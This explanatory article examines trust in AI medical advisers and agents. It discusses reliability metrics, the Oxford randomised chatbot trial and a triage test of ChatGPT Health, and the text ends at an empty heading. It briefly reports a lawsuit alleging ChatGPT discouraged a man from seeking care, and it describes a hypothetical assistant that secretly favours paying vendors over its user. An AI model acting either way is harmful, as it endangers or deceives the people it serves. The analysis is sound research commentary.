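# Trust in AI advisers and agents in medical, therapeutic and personal roles

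## What it means to trust, rely on and be influenced by an AI adviser

An AI adviser recommends what a person should do and leaves the person to do it. An AI agent acts for the person, for example by renewing a prescription, buying something or sending a message. Both now usually run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots. Developers train LLMs to produce text and often to use tools such as a web browser. People ask these systems about their health, distress, relationships and money. Researchers in medicine, psychology, philosophy and engineering study when it is reasonable to depend on the results, and they use the word "trust" for several things.

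People can judge advice before acting on it, but an agent may act before they have judged its decision, and they may never do so. For example, a woman of sixty feels a tightness in her chest one evening and describes it to a chatbot, which replies that the most likely cause is a strained muscle and that she should rest. She can still use what she knows about her own heart to decide whether to go to bed, ring her daughter or call an ambulance. A week later, she asks an agent to reorder her blood-pressure tablets, and it picks a product on the pharmacy's site and pays for it. If it picks the wrong strength, the tablets are already on their way, and she will catch the mistake only if she checks the label carefully.

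In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that systems with more autonomy should meet stricter requirements. They write that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant yet unacceptable when it works on its own.

A person's own judgement can also fail as a check on an AI's advice. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, by Yarza Navarro-Schär, describes a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly called his symptoms harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, while people around him urged him to go to hospital. In July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. These are one side's allegations, but if they are true, ChatGPT's advice weakened the judgement he needed to assess it.

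### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude of being willing to be vulnerable to what another does, expecting it to be competent and well directed. The vulnerability is essential because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less they trust that person. Trust is also usually limited to particular tasks. The woman with the tight chest might trust a chatbot to explain a medicine leaflet but not to rule out a heart attack.

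Trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever is trusted, which for an AI adviser includes both the system and the people who make and run it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish actual trustworthiness from the impression people form of it, often from little evidence. Engineers can build a safe system but cannot guarantee that people will trust it. A fluent, friendly manner may also lead people to trust a system that deserves little trust.

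Reliance is a behaviour, which researchers measure by whether a person follows advice. It often doesn't track trust closely. Everett and colleagues describe people who report trusting an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because the stakes frighten them. They also cite a cross-cultural study that found the opposite pattern. Participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their judgements about as much after hearing from either. Surveys of trust are therefore weak evidence about what people will do with a recommendation.

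Computer science, medicine, philosophy and social science share no definition of trust in AI. Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025) started from this problem when they brought together 18 experts from those fields for *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*. Many questionnaires add to the confusion by mixing questions about willingness to depend on a system with questions about how well it works.

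### Competence and alignment

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2024), gives two conditions for justified trust in an assistant. The assistant must be competent, meaning that it can do what it is supposed to do, and aligned, meaning that it fits the user's values and interests. Both conditions depend on the developers, who need the skill to build such a system and, for alignment, the motives and commitments to build it for the user's benefit.

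Their example of a holiday assistant shows why competence is not enough for trust. A user thinks of the assistant as a friend who books trips to suit her tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. It may make every booking without a fault, and it would pass any test of booking skill. To judge whether to trust it, she would also need to know who pays the developer, and for what.

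Competence and alignment call for different evidence. To judge competence, a buyer or regulator can look at tests on the tasks people will bring, studies of how people and the system perform together, and monitoring after release. Alignment also requires evidence about what the developer optimises the system for, what it does with personal data, and whether anyone outside the company has checked. Manzini and colleagues ask for evidence at three levels (the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and outside governance) because users can see little of the first two and developers have commercial reasons to present both favourably. They regard even this documentation as a sign of trustworthiness rather than full proof.

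*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) describes relying on a conversational agent as a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone delegates authority to a party with different goals or incentives. Medicine faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. Doctors therefore have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of loyalty to the patient with consequences for breach. Patients don't have to investigate each doctor's motives, because the duty holds whatever those motives are. The paper proposes designing conversational agents to a similar standard.

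Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that what users want may harm them or others, a problem this account leaves open. The woman with the tight chest would like to hear that it's nothing, but an adviser that tells her so may fail to serve her interests. "Aligned with the user" could mean aligned with either her wishes or her interests.

### Whether a machine is a proper object of trust

Some philosophers argue that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, because only beings with motives can be trusted. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, makes this case with two men who each predict what someone else will do. Stan, a thief, merely relies on a homeowner to leave at nine on Monday, as she always does, so that he can burgle her house. Brendan, who is chronically ill, goes to the family doctor who has looked after him for fifteen years and trusts her to help with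 his pain.

Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance in several ways. For Annette Baier, Brendan trusts his doctor when he depends on her goodwill and not merely on her habits. Karen Jones adds the expectation that the doctor will respond to the thought that he is counting on her. Russell Hardin requires a belief that she takes his interests into account because they are his. Hatherley argues that an AI system meets none of these conditions because it has no motives. His second argument concerns responsibility. Trust places an obligation on a doctor, and patients can blame her if she neglects it. If software misses a diagnosis and a patient dies, it makes no sense to blame the software, so people hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, likewise warns against attributing human moral activities to AI, and criticises a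 European Commission expert group for urging a relationship of trust with it.

Hatherley's argument from goodwill is weaker than the argument from responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people seem to trust strangers without presuming any goodwill in them, and that a confidence trickster counts on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Goodwill therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. These objections don't apply to the argument from responsibility, which needs only the premise that someone must be able to answer for a failure.

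Defenders of the word "trust" reply that users can trust the people behind an AI system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes trust in a "derived sense", which depends on trust in the people who design a system and those who test it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) uses the term "duality of trust" to mean that users rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, compare this to how people trust medicines. Patients take paracetamol because of clinical trials, regulators and decades of use, although its precise mechanism is still unclear.

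Hatherley could accept most of this, since he deals only with trust between persons and sets trust in institutions aside. The two camps disagree mostly about what the word "trust" should apply to. In practice, derived trust in a system has a basis only if some party is actually accountable for that system. One company may train the underlying model while another builds the health product on top of it, and Manzini and colleagues warn that it can then be unclear who is responsible for harm.

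People still treat chatbots as something they can trust. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This finding is about people's psychology and doesn't establish whether their trust is deserved.

### Why average accuracy does not establish reliability

Reliability means performing acceptably every time, across repeated tries, rewordings and unusual cases, and failing in predictable and limited ways. Rabanser and colleagues, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, divide it into four parts:

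- consistency: the same task gives the same result on repeated runs;
- robustness: performance holds up when the wording or the conditions change;
- predictability: the system's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail;
- safety: failures, when they come, do limited harm.

An average success rate doesn't show any of the four. Suppose two agents each fill 90% of medicine orders correctly. One gets every tablet right but always fails on liquids, which make up a tenth of orders, so its users can learn to order liquids themselves. The other fails on one order in ten at random, so its users can't learn which orders to place themselves. If its failures are independent, the chance that it gets twelve monthly refills right in a row is 0.9^12, or about 28%.

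Average accuracy also doesn't show how serious the errors are. Two advisers might both be right 95% of the time on triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care and where. When they are wrong, one sends people with colds to a clinic, while the other tells people having heart attacks to wait until morning. The second kind of error is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case needs.

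More capable models are not automatically more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a set of general assistant tasks and a simulated customer-service desk, repeating each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little. Newer models were better at matching their stated confidence to their results and broke fewer rules, but agents still often failed on a later run at tasks they had already solved. The study used only two benchmarks, one of which had just 26 usable tasks, so the size of the gap may not carry over to health advice.

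Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, require a claim of reliability to include a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. "Right 95% of the time" supplies none of these by itself. They also count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a human, which a plain accuracy score may count as an error. Earlier results may no longer describe the product in use after a developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

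### Following good advice and rejecting bad

Even a reliable adviser is sometimes wrong, so the outcome also depends on whether the person follows the advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that measure these behaviours and argue that measuring trust is not a substitute for measuring reliance.

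Suppose Ruth and Omar each face 100 decisions about whether to see a doctor today or wait, and an AI adviser gives them the right advice in 80 cases and the wrong advice in 20. There are only two options, so rejecting wrong advice means choosing correctly. Ruth trusts the adviser completely and follows it every time. Omar is more selective about which advice he follows.

| | Follows the advice | Rejects the advice |
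|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right (80 cases)** | Appropriate reliance: Ruth 80, Omar 76 | Underreliance: Ruth 0, Omar 4 |
| **Advice is wrong (20 cases)** | Overreliance: Ruth 20, Omar 4 | Appropriate rejection: Ruth 0, Omar 16 |

Ruth makes 80 correct decisions, and Omar makes 76 + 16 = 92. His doubts lead him to reject four good recommendations and sixteen bad ones.

Simply trusting less would not have produced that result. Omar followed the advice 80 times. Someone who followed it 80 times at random would, on average, follow 64 of the right recommendations and reject 4 of the wrong ones, making 68 correct decisions, which is worse than Ruth did. Experimenters therefore learn little from how often people follow an adviser unless they also record when the adviser was right. They typically compare a person's answers before and after the advice.

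Being selective about advice helps only when a person rejects more wrong advice than right advice. If an adviser is right 98 times in 100, doubting it can improve at most two decisions, so a person who wrongly rejects three pieces of good advice ends up worse off than they would with Ruth's habit. The calculation also changes when some errors are more serious than others, since one missed heart attack outweighs many wasted appointments.

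*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) instead sorts advice by whether it is better or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone. This matters when advice is imperfect but still an improvement. A recommendation to see a doctor tomorrow is wrong for someone who needs an ambulance, but it is better than their own plan to wait two weeks.

### Influence on belief, choice and outcome

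Influence is also defined by comparison with what would have happened without the adviser. It is the difference the adviser makes to someone's beliefs, choices or outcomes.

The woman with the tight chest might begin the evening thinking there is an even chance that something is wrong with her heart. After reading the reply, she changes her belief and puts the chance at one in ten. She then makes a choice, which is to stay at home. The outcome is whether she is well or in hospital by morning. None of these steps guarantees the next. She may feel reassured but call an ambulance anyway because her daughter insists, or she may stay at home on bad advice and be all right.

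Effects on worry, choices and outcomes each need their own comparison with what would have happened without the chatbot. A user's worry might have faded within the hour anyway, so a fall in worry after the conversation doesn't show that the conversation caused it. People often consult an adviser when they have half made up their minds. If 600 of 1,000 users with chest pain stay at home, and 580 of them would have done so anyway, the chatbot changed 20 of those decisions. Many pains pass whatever anyone does, and some patients deteriorate after excellent advice, so a good recovery is poor evidence that the advice was good.

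The usual remedy is to compare people who use the system with a control group who do not. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, since otherwise the more anxious people may end up in one group. They must also decide what the control group gets instead, because a chatbot might be better than no help but worse than a web search or a call to a nurse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that compare the decisions people make with AI to those they make alone. This comparison measures the overall benefit but does not show which advice people should have refused.

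The Florida lawsuit shows how hard the question is to answer in a single case. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his decision to stay at home, but no record of the conversation can show whether he would have gone to hospital without it.

### The rule of three

Developers and clinics often report that a system made no dangerous errors in testing. How much this shows depends on the number of cases. If nobody sees a failure in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

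If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 100 cases without a failure, then, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* gives these figures for adverse reactions in drug trials. For a service that handles a million consultations, those rates would mean 30,000 and 3,000 failures. The true numbers may be far lower, even zero, but the test has not ruled out the higher ones. A developer would need 30,000 cases without a failure to bring the limit down to one in 10,000.

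The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. When a study reports zero harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long. For example, a clinic that never follows up with its users will record very few of the heart attacks it missed.

Chatbot test cases can easily fail to be independent. If a tester writes ten vignettes (short written patient cases) and rewords each one ten times, the 100 resulting conversations amount to something closer to ten independent cases. The upper limit for a whole sample also does not apply to every group within it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the rule separately to subgroups such as age bands. If 1,000 test cases produced no failures but only 50 of them involved chest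 pain, the upper limit for people with chest pain is 3/50, or 6%, which is twenty times the 0.3% limit for the whole test.

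## The Oxford trial of chatbots as medical advisers to the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial, run from the University of Oxford, of how chatbots affect medical decisions. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to decide what to do about symptoms described in a written case. Those who consulted a chatbot chose the right kind of care no more often than those who used whatever they would normally use at home, and they were worse at naming the illness. The same chatbots almost always named the illness when the researchers gave them the cases directly.

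### How the trial worked

Three doctors drafted ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right course of action for each. They chose from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve, and the researchers pooled their lists into an answer key. The underlying illnesses ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Each scenario addressed the participant as "you" and included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

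The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for paid research volunteers, paid each of them £2.25 and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups each had a chat window connected to one model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use any method, so the trial compared chatbots with what people already do. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service.

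Most participants completed two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers. For each scenario, participants picked one of the five options and then named every condition they thought relevant to their choice. The option had to match the doctors' answer exactly, but the list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the answer key. The researchers also gave each model the full text of each scenario 60 times to see how it performed without a user.

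### What the trial found

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant condition: model alone** | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| **Relevant condition: mentioned by the model in conversation** | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| **Relevant condition: user's final answer** | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| **Right course of action: model alone** | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| **Right course of action: user's final answer** | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

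On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to The Decoder. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the chatbot users named one in about a third of cases. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions the doctors had listed as red flags.

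The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care. Across all four groups, participants chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to choose less urgent care than the case needed. With 600 answers per group, the trial could easily have missed a true benefit of three or four percentage points, so it is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

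Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News, in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This fits the results on naming conditions well, but it fits the results on urgency less well because the models were much weaker there even without a user. Someone who copied Llama 3's choice of urgency every time would have been wrong in about half the cases. Some of those errors would have been mild, since the scoring counted a choice one step from the doctors' answer as wrong.

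Bean, Payne and colleagues' *Publisher Correction* (2026) changes one mark on the vertical axis from 80 to 40 in the charts of how the models performed on their own. It does not affect the numbers reported above.

### Where the right answers were lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full text. When participants described the case themselves, it mentioned one in about 66% of conversations, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. Fewer than 35% of participants' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by about 29 points between the written scenario and the conversation, and by at least 31 more between the conversation and the final answer. The second drop may understate how often participants left out a relevant condition that GPT-4o had mentioned, because some could have named one that it hadn't.

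Users failed to adopt many of the chatbots' correct suggestions, partly because the chatbots mixed them with wrong ones. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were right. Someone who picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right 34% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions slightly more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest. In an earlier study cited by Bean and colleagues, physicians also benefited little from an LLM, doing only marginally better than physicians without one.

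To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, describes a participant with the gallstones scenario who reported severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour. The participant didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

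The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation with a British user. Some users steered the conversation back on course after such errors. One held back a symptom and later used it to check the model's suggestions. Others judged the model by its manner, including one who explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

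Two participants described symptoms of the subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o and received opposite advice. One reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. The other also reported a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but said the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room or call an ambulance.

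Bean told the *New York Times* that very small words make very big differences, but the word "suddenly" is medically important. A sudden, extremely severe headache is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, and the first participant hadn't said that the pain came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked how it began. GPT-4o didn't, and the symptoms it had been told about already needed urgent attention, since a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also indicate meningitis. The two conversations can't show how much of the difference came from the wording, because an LLM can give different answers to an identical message.

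*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), a further study of the same transcripts, supports the point about questions. Two experts rated twelve of the longest conversations using a scheme designed to assess the communication skills of medical school applicants. The models were polite, but they structured the conversations poorly and rarely asked targeted questions. When one user with months of abdominal pain asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day, the model replied both times that it could not find any information about this. Twelve conversations are too few to compare the models, but they show that users had to do much of the work of the interview.

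### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict the result

Developers often support claims about medical ability with scores on licensing-exam questions. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in the trial's scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used set of exam questions. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the models did better on the exam questions than their users did at naming a relevant condition, and in 26 they also did better than their users did at choosing care. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

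The exam scores for each condition were largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they were a poor guide to which conditions users would find harder. An exam question provides a list of options and all the facts needed to choose between them, selected by an expert. It doesn't test whether a model can discover a missing symptom or whether a worried person will understand the reply. The lack of correlation is less certain than the gap in scores, because there were only six exam questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, which made some of the scores for individual conditions very imprecise.

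Simulated patients did much better than the human participants, although testing with them should come closer to real use because it involves a conversation. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations overall. The simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results also varied far less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

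The simulations were also poor at showing which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients using GPT-4o scored ten points higher for choice of care on one scenario than on another, human users scored only about three points higher. The corresponding differences for the other two models were three points and two, and all three estimates had wide margins of error. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and human scores. Bean and colleagues added both the exam and the simulation comparisons after registering their plan for the trial, so these results are more exploratory than the main ones.

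One likely reason for the failure is that an LLM describes symptoms more tidily than a person does. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared LLM-generated patients with people trained to act as patients, using conversations about respiratory complaints. The LLMs reproduced the clinical content fairly faithfully, but they used a wider vocabulary and fewer hesitations and fillers. The actors worked from a script, so LLMs may well differ even more from someone who is ill and typing on a phone. Bean and colleagues also used a single model for every simulated patient, which removed the differences between people that made the human results so varied.

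### Objections to the trial

The most common objection is that the models were out of date. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and by the time of publication OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4o they tested. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that its newer models were significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The increase in follow-up questions matters more here, because GPT-4o alone already named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time and more medical knowledge could hardly have raised that figure. Asking users better questions might have recovered many of the 29 cases in 100 that were lost before or during the conversation.

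*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models, the latest being GPT-5.2, and found no overall improvement with newer releases in judging how urgently people needed care. Each model chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care for 45 cases based on real people's posts in an online community, with ten attempts per case. The most accurate was an older model, o1-mini, at 74%. Most errors were recommendations to see a doctor when self-care would have been enough. Only two cases were emergencies, so the study provides little evidence on how often models miss them, and it involved no users. OpenAI and its rivals have released stronger models since testing ended in January 2026.

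Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with models from 2026. The nearest large study is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, by Tan, Thompson and colleagues at Google (2026), which randomised 802 people in the US who were preparing for real medical appointments. An AI agent designed for this purpose did better than the control in blinded evaluations by clinicians and in patients' own reports, though the clinicians' and patients' ratings were not significantly correlated. The 460 patients who completed a later survey reported being better prepared. The participants had already decided to see a doctor, so the study does not show whether the agent would help someone decide whether to go.

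That last result is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on users' opinions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (*Towards Better Health Conversations*, 2025) built a chatbot that asks for context before it answers. In a blinded comparison, people with health questions of their own rated it as more helpful and relevant than a standard chatbot. This suggests that users will tolerate questions like those missing from the Oxford transcripts, but it does not establish that their decisions improve. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople gave three chatbots' answers similar ratings, while five physicians saw clear differences in quality.

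A second objection is that the participants were not ill. The Star quotes Ethan Goh of Stanford University as saying that people may behave differently when they ask about their own health. It is hard to guess whether ill people would do better or worse. A person in pain has more reason to read carefully than someone earning £2.25, and can answer questions about the pain that the scenario does not cover. But pain and fear also make it harder to write a clear message. Low motivation affected the control group too, so it can by itself explain why chatbot users did worse at naming conditions only if it harms a conversation more than a web search.

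The doctors also wrote all ten scenarios, choosing common conditions with answers that would be clear to any trained professional. Bean and colleagues accept that results might differ for rarer illnesses. Ten scenarios are a small sample of medicine, however many people answer them. The statistical tests also treated the 600 answers in each group as independent even though most participants gave two, which makes the results look somewhat more precise than they are. The gap between the models' performance alone and their users' performance is too large for this to explain.

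Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) state in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that Prolific, which supplied the participants, was among the funders. They recommend that developers test medical chatbots with real users before release. Prolific sells access to such users, so it would benefit if developers did this. The researchers also state that the funders had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and they have made the transcripts public for others to check.

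### The preformulation gap

The written scenarios made the task easier than real life in one respect, because participants had a clear, doctor-approved description of the symptoms. A sick person has to notice the symptoms, decide which ones are worth mentioning and find words for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests of medical LLMs skip this stage. It uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague or misleading complaint and a problem that a clinician can work on.

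Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which means interviewing the patient about the problem and its background. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which doctors made a diagnosis from the referral letter and the history, before any examination or tests. This diagnosis matched the final one in 66 of 80 new outpatients. If a test begins with a complete case, someone else has already taken the history, and a high score does not show that the model could have taken it.

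The researchers wrote four cases that begin with a short, harmless-sounding message. In one, the patient types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". The next few messages show that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely, which suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication. In July 2026, they ran each case on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice, correct unsafe plans and finish with a summary for a clinician.

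In 9 of 12 runs without the instruction, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, which they never did with the instruction. Many of the 9 replies also contained questions, but a patient might have felt reassured by the first few lines and stopped reading before reaching them. When the first message was "chest hurt", all three models began with emergency warnings and questions, which suggests that they are most likely to skip the interview when the patient doesn't sound worried.

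Once the patient revealed the dangerous facts, all three models recognised them and urged the patient to get care, with or without the instruction. They also corrected every unsafe plan except in one case, when a 60-year-old with stomach pain said he would "drink and sleep" and the OpenAI model took him to mean water and approved of small sips. Hua and colleagues therefore do not conclude that current assistants usually miss emergencies. Their results are more encouraging than those of a separate test they cite, in which ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in more than half of the emergencies.

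Because a fixed script reveals the dangerous facts whether or not the model asks about them, a second set of runs used another LLM as the patient. It gave clinical information only in reply to questions, until a scripted remark revealed the danger. In the calf-pain case, which involved a possible blood clot, the models uncovered the patient's recent long car journey before that remark in all six runs. The instruction made the models ask questions before advising, but in the vomiting case they missed the most important one. They uncovered the patient's diabetes in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it.

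These results come from only four cases, with one run per model and condition. The researchers did not include harmless cases to check for unnecessary alarm, and they did the scoring themselves without blinding. Like the simulated patients in the Oxford trial, the LLM that played the patient may not behave as a real person would. A real person might have mentioned the diabetes unprompted, or stopped typing after the first reply.

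## The emergency triage test of ChatGPT Health and its replication

ChatGPT Health is a feature of ChatGPT that can answer health questions using a person's own medical records. OpenAI launched it in January 2026, and within days researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether it would send people with emergencies to hospital. They reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. A second group later tested other models on the same cases and found that the under-triage rate depended heavily on how researchers asked for the answer. Neither study included human users, as the Oxford trial did, so both tested only the advice.

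### The product

OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users on January 7, with a waiting list for everyone else, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). Users in the US could connect their medical records, and iPhone owners could add data from Apple Health. ChatGPT could then use earlier blood tests to help explain a new one, or help someone prepare for an appointment.

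OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the wider release, which began on July 23 for US adults, including those on the free plan. Early users had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate Health space, so OpenAI now lets ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation. ChatGPT asks permission each time unless the user turns the prompts off. OpenAI says it does not use connected records to train its main models or target advertisements. These promises matter because HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not cover consumer health apps (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*).

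More than 260 physicians had given OpenAI feedback on its models' answers by the January launch. The company also scored the underlying model on HealthBench, its own set of health conversations, using criteria written by physicians. Other physicians tested the July version before release. These checks assessed the quality of the answers, and neither announcement reports a trial of what users did after reading them.

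### Why US law did not require a trial

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then require evidence before the software goes on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded from this definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosis or treatment. It also excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions, but not software that advises patients. General health information, such as an online medical encyclopaedia, is not a device either.

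On January 6, 2026, the day before ChatGPT Health launched, the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on decision support. Under the wellness guidance, the agency does not review low-risk products whose makers claim only to promote general health or to help people live well with a chronic condition. The revision extended this policy to some wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, as long as their makers don't offer the readings for diagnosis or treatment.

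OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". If that description holds, the product is outside the FDA's device rules and needs no trial before launch. But the FDA can also infer intended use from a product's design and advertising. OpenAI's January announcement says physicians helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", and advice about urgency is triage. Even if the FDA ruled that ChatGPT Health is a device, it might not require a trial, since it clears many devices based on their similarity to ones already on the market.

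### How the triage test worked

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied four details in each of these 60 vignettes: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport. Each detail had two settings, so each vignette had 16 variants, which gave 960 responses in total.

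The team collected the responses on January 9–11 through the ordinary web page, starting a new conversation each time. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, write a short explanation and choose one letter:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first. Three physicians on the team set the correct answers using published guidelines. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters, and ChatGPT Health almost always chose one of them. It did much worse on the other half, which had a single correct answer.

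| Correct answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: home** | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| **B: weeks** | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| **C: 24–48 hours** | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| **D: emergency** | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The errors on mild cases came mostly from vignettes without measurements. ChatGPT Health unnecessarily sent 95% of those patients to a doctor, compared with 34% when the vignette included reassuring test results. Its stated confidence did not help identify errors, averaging 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared responses to the same vignette.

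### The emergencies behind the 52%

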